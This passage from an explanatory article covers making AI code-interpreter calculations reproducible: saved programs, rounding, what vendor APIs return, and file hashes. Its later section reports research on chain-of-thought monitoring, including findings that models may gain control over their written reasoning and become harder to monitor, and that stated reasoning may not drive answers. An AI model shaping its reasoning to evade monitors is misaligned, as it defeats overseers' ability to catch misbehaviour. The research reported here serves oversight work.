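| The time and time zone | "Today" moves, and with it the number of months |
| Every reply from the network | The page or the exchange rate is no longer the same |

With saved copies of the files and replies, a run that originally brought in information from outside becomes one that anybody can repeat.

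Two runs can give very slightly different results even when nothing is missing. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A library that divides a long sum among several processors may add the parts in a different order on another machine, so anyone comparing two runs should allow for a difference in the last digits.

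Rerunning a saved program is also easier than reproducing the whole answer. Getting the same program from the question again would require the same weights, context and random draws, and a company may withdraw a model at any time. With the saved program, a reader can also change an input, which is a more useful test than repeating the run exactly. The unchanged program would print 3,727.08 for the saver every time, but changing 0.04 to 0.03 takes a second and shows how much the result depends on the one number that nobody has checked.

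### What products return

OpenAI's interpreter gives developers a record of each call. According to *Class ResponseCodeInterpreterToolCall*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's programming libraries, the record includes the code, a container identifier, the outputs and a status such as "completed" or "failed". The outputs may be missing unless the developer requests them. In *BUG*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that the outputs stayed empty until the request included a particular setting, which the documentation did not mention at the time.

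When a program creates a chart or a spreadsheet, OpenAI attaches a citation to the model's message with the file's name and its container. This leads from the message to the file, but not from a number in the file to the data behind it. Once the container expires, the citation points to nothing. OpenAI recommends that developers store everything they need on their own systems.

With Alibaba's Qwen models, whether developers can inspect the code that ran depends on which of three interfaces they use. Alibaba's documentation for its code interpreter says that the Chat Completions interface does not return the code, and refers developers who want to see it to the other two. In the page's example, the model is asked for 12 to the power of 3 and replies with 1,728 and a short calculation (12 × 12 × 12 = 144 × 12), so a reader could not tell from the reply whether Python had run.

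A developer can make up for some of the gaps by having the program print what the record lacks. Two more lines in the savings program would print the version of Python and a SHA-256 code for the balance file:

```python
import sys, hashlib; print(sys.version)
print(hashlib.sha256(open("balance.txt", "rb").read()).hexdigest())
```

A file's hash changes if the file changes, so anyone who later receives a copy can check it against the recorded hash to confirm that it is the right one. If nobody kept the file, it can't be recovered from its hash.

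### Why the model wrote this program

Even a complete log does not show why the model wrote one program rather than another. If the saver had not mentioned how often the bank adds interest, the log would contain a program that compounds monthly, and every number in it could be correctly labeled. But the log would not show whether the model used monthly compounding because of information about the bank, because it is the most common textbook example, or without comparing it with any alternatives.

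The model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the closest thing to an explanation of its answer. If the reasoning included a sentence such as "the bank doesn't say, so I'll assume monthly", the saver would know what to check. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading this reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than looking at actions and outputs alone.

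But users often can't read the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared what companies said in their documentation in May 2026. OpenAI returned summaries of the reasoning and a count of its tokens, but not the text. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, though its Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. A summary may well omit a passing assumption about compounding.

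The reasoning may also become less informative. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, using two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how far it can control what its reasoning contains. Models that predicted ordinary text better after their first stage of training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor in this way. On 5 December, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link with text prediction in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought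 monitorability*, and called on all the leading laboratories to publish their figures, as OpenAI had done.

The savings program is short enough that a current model could easily write it without any visible reasoning. When a reason does appear, the model generated it before the program, but it may or may not have determined what the model wrote next. Somov and colleagues edited the written steps leading up to models' answers and found that many of the answers did not change.

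Varying the question can reveal some of what the reasoning leaves out. A developer could ask for the program 20 times with the words "monthly compounding" in the question and 20 times without them. If all 40 programs compound monthly, the words probably made no difference. If the second 20 programs are split between monthly and yearly compounding, the choice depends partly on random sampling, and the saver needs to ask the bank which one applies.
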